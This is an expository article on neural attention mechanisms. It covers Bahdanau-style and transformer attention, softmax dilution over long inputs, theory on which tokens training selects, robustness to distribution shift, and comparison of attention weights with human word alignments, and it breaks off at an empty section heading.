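# Neural Attention in Sequence Models: Selecting Relevant Inputs and Robustness to Distribution Shift

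## How attention weighs inputs, and what relevance and robustness mean

Attention is a component of neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence. For each output, it computes a score for every element of the input, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average of the elements, so that some count more than others. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for machine translation in 2014. Since 2017 it has been the core of the transformer, the type of network used in today's large language models.

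Descriptions of attention often also say that the weights pick out the relevant inputs. They add that a model which does this stays accurate when its data change, because the rest of the input gets little weight. Checking either claim requires knowing how the weights are computed and what "relevant" and "stays accurate" mean.

### One vector for a whole sentence

Before attention, neural translation systems consisted of two recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The first network, the encoder, processes the source sentence using the rule hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the word at position t, hₜ is the hidden state after that word, and f is a function with learned parameters. The hidden state after the last word summarizes the sentence. The second network, the decoder, produces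 the translation one word at a time from that summary and the words it has already produced. The summary has the same length whether the sentence has five words or sixty.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, measured the weakness of this design on English-to-French translation. They scored translations with BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002). BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of a translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word phrases that also occur in a human reference translation (with a cap on repeats), multiplied by a penalty for translations that are too short. On a scale from 0 to 100, the encoder-decoder scored 20.99 on test sentences of 10 to 20 words and only 13.92 on test sentences of all lengths. Moses, a conventional system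 that translates phrase by phrase, scored 32.00 and 33.30, so the encoder-decoder's lower score on all lengths was not simply due to longer sentences being harder to translate. Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that a fixed-length vector has too little room for a long sentence, so the network may "sacrifice" some of the content to keep the rest.

BLEU scores from different papers are hard to compare because common ways of computing them can give results that differ by up to 1.8 points, as Post (2018) found in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*. BLEU also gives low scores to good translations that use unexpected words. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), human graders rated two translations of the Greek physician Galen as nearly perfect, but their BLEU scores were 9.1 and 13.8. Large differences between scores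 in one paper, on one test set, are still informative.

Besides limited capacity, a shortage of long training sentences may also have made long sentences hard to translate. Cho and colleagues had trained their networks on sentences of at most 30 words, so many test sentences were longer than anything in the training data. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) describes the same problem and adds that few training corpora contain enough long sentences to solve it. Another possible cause was the distance between corresponding words in the source and the translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) built a much larger encoder-decoder, which represented each sentence with 8,000 numbers, and fed it the source sentence backwards. Reversal alone raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6, and the system had no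 trouble with long sentences. They had no complete explanation, but suspected that reversal helped training by placing the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) points out that this method assumes both languages put their words in much the same order.

Later evidence supports a weaker form of the capacity explanation. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) compares two deep models, one with a fixed vector and one with attention. The fixed-vector model's quality dropped on long sentences and it began to fall behind, while the attention model maintained its quality even past 70 words. Larger models and training techniques had raised the length limit well beyond the one Cho and colleagues found, but had not removed it.

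### A new average for every output word

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the fixed-length vector was the bottleneck and removed it. Their model keeps one vector for each source word and computes a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation.

The encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. For the word at position j, the model joins their two hidden states into a single vector hⱼ of 2,000 numbers, which Bahdanau and colleagues call an annotation. Each hidden state reflects all the words its network has read so far, so hⱼ describes word j together with its context, especially the nearest words. A weight on hⱼ therefore also covers the words around word j, which complicates reading attention weights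 as a list of important words.

Suppose the decoder has produced i − 1 words and its hidden state is sᵢ₋₁. The model now computes one attention score for each source position:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ) = vₐᵀ tanh(Wₐsᵢ₋₁ + Uₐhⱼ)

The function a is a small network with a single hidden layer. The matrices Wₐ and Uₐ convert the decoder state and the annotation into vectors of 1,000 numbers each, which the model adds. Then tanh maps each sum to a value between −1 and 1, and the vector vₐ combines the 1,000 results into one score. A high score means that the source text around position j matches what the decoder needs next. Since the score depends on content, the largest weight can move to any position. In Alex Graves's earlier mechanism for synthesising handwriting, it could only move forward, which Bahdanau and colleagues considered a severe limitation for translation because word order often changes.

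The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights yield the context vector cᵢ:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

If three source words have scores 2, 1 and 0, exponentiating gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so even the word with a score of 0 gets 9 percent of the weight. If the annotations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), using two numbers each instead of 2,000, the context vector is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335).

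The decoder computes its next state from its previous state, the last word it produced and the context vector: sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, cᵢ). From these it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Because the context vector is only one of several inputs, the attention weights may hardly matter at a step where the French words so far make the next one nearly certain. The older encoder-decoder is the special case in which every cᵢ equals the final state of the left-to-right encoder.

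Bahdanau and colleagues suggest reading αᵢⱼ as the probability that target word i is a translation of source word j, which makes cᵢ the "expected annotation". Training does not enforce that reading. The training data are sentence pairs that don't mark which words correspond, and the only objective is to give the correct translation a high probability. Every operation from the scores to the output is smooth, so training can adjust vₐ, Wₐ and Uₐ along with the rest of the network using backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. If more weight on an annotation would have made the correct word more probable, the update raises that annotation's score. Training therefore favours weights that reduce the error on the training data, and they reflect relevance in any other sense only as far as that helps reduce the error.

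Attention must compute one score for every pair of source and target words, which makes 900 scores for a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this was tolerable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but might be an obstacle in other tasks. With attention, their best model maintained its BLEU score on sentences of 50 words or more, while the fixed-vector model's score fell sharply.

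### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, restated the operation in more general terms and built a whole network, the transformer, around it. Each input has a key and a value, both vectors. A query vector is compared with each key to determine the weight of that input's value in the average. In the 2014 model, the decoder state is the query, and each annotation serves as both key and value. In the transformer, separate learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values, so an input can be matched on one set of features and contribute another.

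The transformer also replaces the small scoring network with a dot product, which multiplies query and key number by number and adds the results. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and with dₖ as the length of a key, the operation reads:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

A query of (2, 1) and keys of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2) give the dot products 2, 1 and 0, the same scores as in the example above. Dividing by √2 shrinks them to 1.414, 0.707 and 0, and the weights become 0.576, 0.284 and 0.140, which is flatter than before. The division keeps scores from growing with dₖ, the number of components in each vector. If the components of query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so vectors with many components produce large scores. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one input, and the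 gradients used in training become tiny. Vaswani and colleagues preferred the dot product to the 2014 scorer because it runs much faster and takes less memory on standard hardware.

Attention in the 2014 model linked a decoder to an encoder. The transformer keeps such layers, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder. It also adds self-attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence and each word's vector becomes a weighted average over that sequence. In the decoder's self-attention, the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero and stops the network from using words it has not yet produced.

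Averaging blurs detail, so transformers run several attention operations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values, and the model joins the heads' outputs and passes them through one more matrix. The original transformer has eight heads per attention layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. It has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with two kinds of attention in each decoder layer, for a total of 144 heads. A word in such a network therefore has no single attention weight. Weights in the upper layers also don't correspond to individual words, because each position there already combines information from many words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, suspected that this kind of mixing is the main reason why attention weights often explain a model's output poorly.

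### Three senses of "relevant"

Researchers who say that attention selects relevant inputs may mean any of three things.

An input has annotated relevance if a human annotator would mark it as the one that matters. DeYoung and colleagues assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support an answer. Annotators mostly agree, though far from perfectly. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.85 for checking factual claims and 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The marks are also often incomplete, because an annotator who has found enough evidence may stop looking.

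An input is causally relevant to a model if removing or changing it changes the model's output. DeYoung and colleagues measure this in two ways. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's answer drops when the experimenter deletes the supposedly important words. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. Sufficiency measures whether those words alone are enough to support the same answer.

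Task relevance concerns the problem itself. An input is relevant if the correct answer depends on it, whatever the model does.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review by Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), includes two cases in which an input's effect on a model's output differs greatly from its relevance to the correct answer. Some classifiers of abusive language gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" often occurred in the toxic comments of their training data. The word had a strong causal effect on the output but no bearing on the correct answer. The second case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The correct answer depends on the premise, and the instructions for one of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets required annotators to mark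 a word in the premise for every contradiction. But models can often get the answer from the hypothesis alone, for instance by treating a negation as a sign of contradiction, and a model that relies on this shortcut hardly uses the premise.

The same distinction applies to explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is plausible but unrelated to the model's computation. They think this may be the worst case.

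*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that explanations are commonly compared with human annotations to measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this comparison cannot measure faithfulness. People who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation, and their annotations reflect what a model should do, while a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to show what went wrong. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions but would not show how the model reasoned.

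Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the model or its input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. For example, an explanation that stays the same after someone randomises the model's parameters explains nothing about that model. Deleting words treats each input's contribution as independent of the others, so when two sentences state the same fact, deleting either may not change the output even though the model uses both. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail in some cases, because any summary loses information. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, by task or type of input, rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

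### Distribution shift and robustness

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Hupkes and colleagues factorise the data distribution as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where x is an input and y its correct output. In covariate shift, only p(x) changes, so the inputs differ but the correct output for a given input stays the same. When p(y|x) changes, the same input has a different correct output. Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls it concept shift and uses "label shift" for something else. Four concrete kinds of shift matter most for attention.

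The mix of inputs can change after training. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as sub-population shift, in which the training data blend several domains in fixed proportions. For example, a customer-service model may be trained on nine billing questions for every technical one and then be used on the reverse mix. In the extreme case, a group has no training examples.

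Input length can change between training and testing. Cho and colleagues, for example, trained on sentences of at most 30 words but included longer ones in the test. Longer inputs also tend to contain more distractors, which are elements irrelevant to the correct answer.

The domain, meaning the topic or style of the text, can change, as when a translation system trained on edited prose has to handle internet posts. A new domain can also change the correct answer for the same input. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

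A spurious correlation in the training data may no longer hold when the model is used. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with images of coloured shapes. If most ellipses in the training data are blue and most hearts are red, a model can learn to identify the shape from the colour, and it will fail once every colour is equally common for every shape. Of the four shifts, this one tests selection most directly, because the model relies on a part of the input that never determined the answer.

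Robustness is how little performance falls under a stated shift. It doesn't measure the starting level, so a model that drops from 95 to 85 percent accuracy is less robust than one that drops from 60 to 58, but far more useful. Performance may also fall only because the new test is harder. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, avoided that problem by comparing each model with a version fine-tuned on data that matched the new conditions. They fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on real user prompts and tested them on prompts from later months, other groups of users or other places, and a stronger model judged the results. The models without matching data lost 73 percent of the comparisons on average, and 88 percent when the users came from a different group. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*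 (2025) describes large language models as fairly resistant to mild shifts but prone to abrupt failure under severe ones, so the result may depend on the size of the shift and of the model.

Many experiments never establish that a shift took place. Hupkes and colleagues found enough of them to create a separate category, "assumed shift". Often the shift could not be confirmed because the models' training data were not public. Seegmiller and Preum make the same criticism of earlier tests of language models. A good score on such a test may reflect robustness, or the training data may have included similar examples.

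### What a claim of robustness has to establish

The argument from attention to robustness needs three statements to be true together:

1. The attention weights reflect how much each input influences the output.
2. The inputs with the most influence are the ones on which the correct answer depends.
3. Both of these remain true after the shift.

Each requirement can fail while the others hold. Weights can be a poor guide to influence because annotations mix neighbouring words and the decoder has other sources of information. In the toxicity classifier, an irrelevant word influenced the output. The hardest requirement to meet is that both hold after the shift, since the parameters that produce the scores stay fixed after training. If Wₐ and Uₐ learned to match annotations from sentences of up to 30 words, nothing in the procedure guarantees sensible scores for 60-word sentences. The model can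 also select the correct input and still fail if that input is unfamiliar, such as a word outside its vocabulary.

Good performance after a shift does not confirm the argument either. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 image models and found that pretraining on other data and artificially varying the training examples often brought large gains, though no method was best across all datasets and shifts. A network with attention may be robust for similar reasons. To attribute the robustness to the attention weights, an experimenter has to change them, or the inputs they favour, and measure the effect before and after the shift. Agreement between the weights and the inputs people mark as relevant is weaker evidence, because the output may not depend on the weights even when they look right to people.

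## What the mathematics of softmax weighting guarantees

The softmax formula, exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ), settles part of this argument before any experiment, because it limits selection whatever the network has learned.

### Every input gets some weight

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax gives a positive weight to every input with a finite score. A distractor's weight can be very small, but it is zero only if the network sets the score to minus infinity, as the transformer's decoder does for later positions. Every other distractor therefore adds some of its value vector to the context vector. The size of this contribution depends on the value vector as well as the weight. A distractor with a weight of 0.01 and a value vector 100 times as long as the others contributes as much as one of the others would with a weight of 1.

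The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number c to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), which cancels. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same weights as scores of −98, −99 and −100, namely 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a low score means a poor match, nothing in the second set matches the query, yet the weights still sum to one.

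A null element removes this problem. It is an extra entry with a fixed score and a value vector of zeros, so any weight on it adds nothing to the context vector. If the null element has a score of 5 and nine ordinary inputs have scores of 0, the null element gets 0.94 of the weight and the context vector is close to zero. If the score of one ordinary input then rises to 10, that input gets 0.99 of the weight.

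Softmax networks can also develop a null element during training, and some tasks require it. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied sequences that begin with a contentless start marker and contain one trigger later on. The model must output the average of the content so far at the trigger and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proved that any one-layer softmax model with a small enough error puts nearly all its weight on the start marker at every non-trigger position. If a content element kept much weight at those positions, its value vector would have to be close to zero, so the model could not include it in the average at the trigger. ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, solves the task exactly with no weight on the start marker. A large softmax weight can therefore mean that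 the head has nothing to contribute at that position, as with the "attention sinks" common in large language models.

### Long inputs dilute the weight

Suppose one of n inputs is relevant and scores D higher than each of the n − 1 distractors, which all have the same score. Its weight is

w = exp(D) / (exp(D) + n − 1)

and solving for D gives the margin that a chosen weight requires:

D = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

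| Inputs (n) | Weight when D = 5 | D needed for a weight of 0.5 | D needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.60 | 6.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.91 | 9.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.21 | 11.41 |

With D = 5, the relevant input's score stays 5 above each distractor's, but at 10,000 inputs the distractors together get more than 98 percent of the weight. To keep the relevant input's weight the same, the margin must grow by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. That growth is slow, but nothing in a trained network guarantees that the margin will increase with length.

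A small weight on the relevant input doesn't always mean its information is lost. If the distractors' value vectors are independent, average to zero and are as large as the relevant one, they mostly cancel. The relevant part of the context vector is then about exp(D) / √(n − 1) times as large as the distractors' part. For D = 5, that ratio is 4.7 at 1,000 inputs and 1.5 at 10,000, so later layers could still recover the signal in the shorter input. If the distractors' value vectors all point the same way, for example because they support the same wrong answer, they don't cancel. At 1,000 inputs, their combined weight is 0.87, compared with 0.13 for the relevant input.

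*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that dilution occurs even when the distractors' scores differ. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. No weight can exceed exp(δ) / n, because the numerator is at most the exponential of the highest score and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least the exponential of the lowest. If δ has a fixed upper limit, every weight must approach zero as n grows. The paper also shows that δ has such a limit in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and attention over the whole input. Enough extra text will therefore dilute any head in such a transformer, however sharply it selects at the lengths used in training.

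How much text is enough depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two of Google's open language models, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens (the words or word pieces a model processes). The average across heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. A head with a spread of 5.69 can put at most 7 percent of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. But the spread varies greatly between heads, and the largest in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which allows a weight above 99 percent at that length.

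With dot-product scores, the spread between scores can grow only if the query and key matrices or the vectors they multiply grow. Veličković and colleagues warn that forcing the matrices to be large encourages overfitting and makes it more likely that the wrong item gets the top score, in which case sharpening the weights would increase the error. They got a small gain from a milder correction that sharpens the softmax only when the weights are too evenly distributed. On a task of finding the largest item in a set, it raised the accuracy of a model trained on at most 16 items from 53.8 to 57.7 percent on sets of 1,024 items.

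### A shift can rescale the scores

Multiplying every score by the same positive factor keeps the ranking but changes the weights. Multiplying the scores 2, 1 and 0 by 3 gives weights of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, while multiplying them by 0.2 gives 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269. The best-matching input stays first in both cases, but the context vector is almost a copy of that input's value with the larger factor and close to a plain average of all the values with the smaller one. A dot product is proportional to the length of the query vector, so a shift that only makes queries longer or shorter has this effect. Transformers usually rescale vectors to a standard length, which limits the problem, but the scores also depend on the vectors' directions.

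*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of direction for a one-layer softmax model. Each prompt contains examples x with answers y = w·x, followed by a query x without its answer. The rule w is new in every prompt, so the model has to find examples whose x matches the query and copy their y. In training, every x is one of K perpendicular vectors, or features. The paper then derives the exact error for a different set of K perpendicular features, without assuming that the two sets are alike.

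The result depends on how much of each new feature lies in the space spanned by the training features. If none of it does, all scores are equal, each of the K features gets a weight of 1/K, and the model does no better than guessing. If all features tilt out of the training space by the same angle θ, the formula implies that every margin is multiplied by cos²θ. With ten features, a tilt of 60 degrees cuts a margin of 5 to 1.25 and lowers the correct feature's weight from 0.94 to 0.28. Small changes within the training space do little harm, but a query equal to the average direction of the training features also produces uniform weights.

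The theory covers only one layer. Deng and colleagues also trained BERT, a standard transformer for text classification, on natural language inference, using sentence pairs from fiction. In three of four other genres, its error rose as the text became less similar to fiction. This fits the theory, but the rise alone does not show that the attention weights caused it.

Scores can also grow so large that nearly all the weight falls on one input. *SSA* (2025) argues that this saturation is a main cause of failure after a shift when the answer depends on many inputs, and *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a case in which attention narrowed to the equivalent of about 1.8 inputs. The tiny gradients that come with large scores also follow from the formula. A small change in an input's score changes its weight w by w(1 − w) times as much,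 a factor of 0.24 at a weight of 0.402 but only 0.05 at 0.950. A scorer that puts nearly all the weight on the wrong input therefore gets little gradient to correct it.

### Training need not find the cause

Rescaling and dilution can spoil a correct selection, but the training data may also leave the correct selection undetermined. Suppose the correct answer depends on the token with one property, the cause. In the training data, that token always has a second property, a marker with no bearing on the answer. For example, the sentence that answers a question might always be in bold. Each token can be written as a pair (marker, cause), so the relevant token is (1, 1) and the one distractor is (0, 0). The scorer multiplies each entry in the pair by its own learned number and adds the results.

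A scorer with coefficients (4, 0) uses only the marker, one with (0, 4) uses only the cause, and one with (2, 2) uses both. All three give the relevant token a score of 4 and the distractor a score of 0, so the relevant token gets an attention weight of 0.98. They fit the training data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Now suppose the marker and the cause sit on different tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scorer (4, 0) puts 0.98 of the weight on the marker, (0, 4) puts 0.98 on the cause, and (2, 2) puts 0.5 on each. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a similar failure in trained one-layer models, which ended with up to 0.987 of their attention on a shortcut token in a setting where none of 30 runs learned the general rule.

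### What gradient descent selects

Gradient descent, the usual training method, may still favour one of several equally good scorers. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) studied which one it favours in a simple model with a single trainable query p. The model takes a softmax-weighted average of the tokens, and a prediction head v converts that average into a yes-or-no answer. With v fixed, they call a token optimal if it pushes the answer furthest towards the correct training label.

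Under suitable conditions, the direction of p provably approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the shortest p for which, in every training input, the chosen token scores at least 1 higher than every other token. The length of p grows without limit, so the chosen token's weight approaches one. This gives a formal basis for the claim that attention learns to select.

These results hold only under narrow conditions, including that some p can separate the chosen tokens from the others. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that training converges to the optimal tokens from any starting point only for a single training input whose other tokens all contribute equally. In general, a run converges to a locally optimal choice if it starts close enough to it. In such a choice, each selected token scores higher than its closest competitors but not necessarily every other token. For training p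 and v together, they analysed the best solutions under gradually looser limits on parameter size, not gradient descent itself.

The shortest p that separates (1, 1) from (0, 0) by a margin of 1 is (0.5, 0.5), so the theorem predicts that training on the marker and the cause leads to the scorer that splits its weight evenly after the shift. If the marker is twice as strong, so that the relevant token is (2, 1), the solution points along (2, 1). Scaled to give a training score of 4, it is (1.6, 0.8). When the two properties appear on different tokens, the token with the marker scores 3.2 and the one with the cause scores 0.8. The marker token, which is the wrong one, therefore gets 0.92 of the weight, and further training pushes this towards 1. Max-margin selection favours the property with the larger numerical values, whether or not the answer depends on it. The theorem describes only what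 the model selects on the training set, so it does not assume that test data resemble the training data.

Training can produce sharp weights even when selection has no purpose. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed a model with trainable scores and value vectors and one fixed target. Training from equal weights drives one weight towards one and the rest towards zero, even though many sets of weights, including uniform ones, could fit the target equally well. The entry that gains the weight is the one whose random initial value vector agrees best with the target. A slightly better match gives an entry slightly more weight, so its value vector learns faster, which raises its score further. The order of the entries never changes during training. A transformer's value vectors depend on its input, so chance need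 not decide which entry gains the weight there, but a weight near one is not by itself evidence of relevance.

Errors in the training labels add another risk. In *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024), a model could fit mislabelled training examples by selecting irrelevant tokens. When the noise was large compared with the signal, test accuracy was 0.87. When the two were better balanced, the model still fitted the wrong labels, but test accuracy was 1.0. When the signal was strong, the model selected the relevant token even in the mislabelled examples.

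### Tasks that attention provably solves

For tasks in which the training data clearly identify the tokens that the correct answer depends on, some theorems show that attention finds those tokens.

In sparse token selection, the input consists of T random vectors and a list of q positions, and the correct output is the average of the vectors at those positions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* that gradient descent brings the error of a one-layer softmax transformer as close to zero as desired. The proof assumes that training minimises the average error over all possible inputs, which amounts to unlimited data. The transformer needs a width of only about d + q log T, where d is the length of each vector. A fully connected network, which has no attention, needs at least Td units in its first layer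 to bring the error close to zero.

Unlike most results of this kind, this one covers a distribution shift. If the model trains on sequences of length T₁ until its error is ε, its error at a greater length T₂ is at most a constant times ε(T₂ / T₁)². The ratio is squared because, by the dilution formula, the weight that leaks to other positions grows roughly in proportion to the length, and squared error grows with the square of the leak. In the experiment, models trained at length 200 also solved sequences of length 250 to 400.

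This guarantee requires random position codes, the vectors that give each token's place in the sequence. With fixed codes, the error on longer sequences never fell below a certain level. The guarantee also assumes that the vectors follow the same distribution as before and that the input still lists the relevant positions, which rules out misleading markers.

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, studied a task in which the answer depends on one token at a random position. That token tends to point in a hidden direction, which the model must learn in order to find the token. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) had already shown that training a simplified attention layer can recover this structure. Duranthon and colleagues proved that softmax attention can reach the lowest error any method could achieve, while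 linear attention, which uses 1 plus the score as the weight, cannot. With limited training data, softmax falls short of that optimum but still beats linear attention.

Softmax does well here because the best prediction weights each token by the probability that it is the relevant one, and in this task that probability is exactly a softmax of the scores. Bahdanau and colleagues proposed this interpretation of attention weights for translation. The same parameters are best at every length, so dilution is not always a fault, since it is less certain which token matters when there are more candidates.

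Duranthon and colleagues assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and the optimal scale of the scores depends on that distribution. In one version of the task, the correct multiplier for the scores is the square root of the signal strength. If the signal became four times weaker after training, the correct multiplier would halve, but the model would still use the old one and put too much weight on the highest-scoring token.

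*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) extends the max-margin result to squared error, the loss used in these two tasks. In a minimal model that must find an earlier matching element and copy from it, the weight on the true match approaches one, but this result, too, describes selection on the training data.

### Low sensitivity and robustness

Another argument for robustness does not rely on selection. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as how often a random change to one token changes a model's prediction. It presents two theorems, both for inputs made of +1s and −1s.

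One theorem implies that very wide transformers with linear attention instead of softmax tend to learn functions with few interacting inputs, which have low sensitivity, before functions with many. The ordering is only partial, because it holds separately for even and odd numbers of interacting inputs.

The other theorem applies to any yes-or-no function, with or without attention. Let S be the largest number of single inputs that could each flip the answer if changed. If each input keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise gets a random one, the answer changes with probability at most 0.5 × (1 − ρ^(S²)). For ρ = 0.9, this bound is 0.17 when S is 2 but 0.46 when S is 5, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss. The theorem does not require test inputs to match the training data, but it covers only random noise, under which the correct answer stays the same.

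Experiments with ordinary softmax transformers are consistent with this. Vasudeva and colleagues trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset to similar training accuracy. Sensitivity was 0.005 for a small vision transformer and 0.083 for ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels instead of using attention. The transformers were also more accurate on almost all of 14 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and weather effects. Training a transformer to be even less sensitive made it more robust, especially to noise and blur, so low sensitivity itself seems to help.

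Selecting only a few inputs can raise a model's sensitivity, because the output then depends heavily on each of them. On a paraphrase dataset, a text transformer had a sensitivity of 0.002 with softmax attention and 0.001 with ReLU attention. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that softmax encourages the model to rely on particular tokens. The difference is small compared with the sensitivity of an LSTM, a recurrent network, which was 0.15.

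Low sensitivity does not protect against spurious correlations either. Vasudeva and colleagues built a dataset in which the training labels could always be predicted from either three copies of one token or the majority among five other tokens, which favoured the correct label by three to two. Relying on the repeated token was the less sensitive solution, because changing one copy left two others, while changing one of the five could reverse the majority. A one-layer softmax model learned to rely on the repeated token and gave it the most attention. When the test data paired that token with the opposite label, accuracy fell to 0. In another version, with one copy of the token and a majority of 12 to 5 among the others, the model relied on the majority, and the same change to the test data reduced accuracy only slightly.

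## Comparing attention weights with human word alignments

In translation, researchers can directly check whether trained attention weights pick out the inputs that people consider relevant, because bilingual readers can mark which source word each translated word came from. In their 2014 paper, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio checked by eye, drawing the weights for four English-French sentence pairs as heat maps, grids in which a brighter cell means a larger weight. They found that the bright cells matched their intuition about which words corresponded. In one example, the largest weight moved backwards through "European Economic Area" as the model wrote "zone économique européenne".

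Four sentences are enough to show that a network trained without any marked word pairs can learn to follow a change in word order, but too few to show how often this happens. Three of the four were picked at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words without unknown words. If only half of such sentences had sensible weights, three random picks would still all look sensible one time in eight. None of the four was long, although attention was introduced to handle long sentences.

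### Turning weights into links

Word alignment is the task of marking which words in a sentence and its translation correspond, using links that each join one source word to one target word. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020) explain in *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* that several annotators usually create the reference links, following shared guidelines. Some datasets distinguish sure links from possible ones.

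The standard measure is the alignment error rate (AER), which Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney introduced in 2000. If S is the set of sure links, P the set of all sure and possible links, and A the set of links a system proposes, then

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Suppose annotators mark four sure links and one possible link. A system proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is possible and one is wrong. Its AER is 1 − (3 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.22. Lower is better, and an AER of 0 means the system found every sure link and proposed nothing outside P.

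To turn attention weights into alignment links, researchers usually link each target word to the source word with the largest weight. This rule ignores the size of that weight, so a largest weight of 0.30 produces the same link as one of 0.97. It also gives every target word exactly one link, while annotators may give it several or none. If target words had 1.2 sure links on average and the system always chose one of them, its alignment error rate (AER) would still be 0.09.

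The annotators mark links for one translation, but the network might write a different one. Experimenters therefore use forced decoding, in which they feed the network the human translation word by word and record the weights at each step. Zenkel and colleagues warn that these weights are unreliable when the next word of the human translation is unexpected, because the network computes them before it receives that word.

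### Recurrent networks compared with conventional aligners

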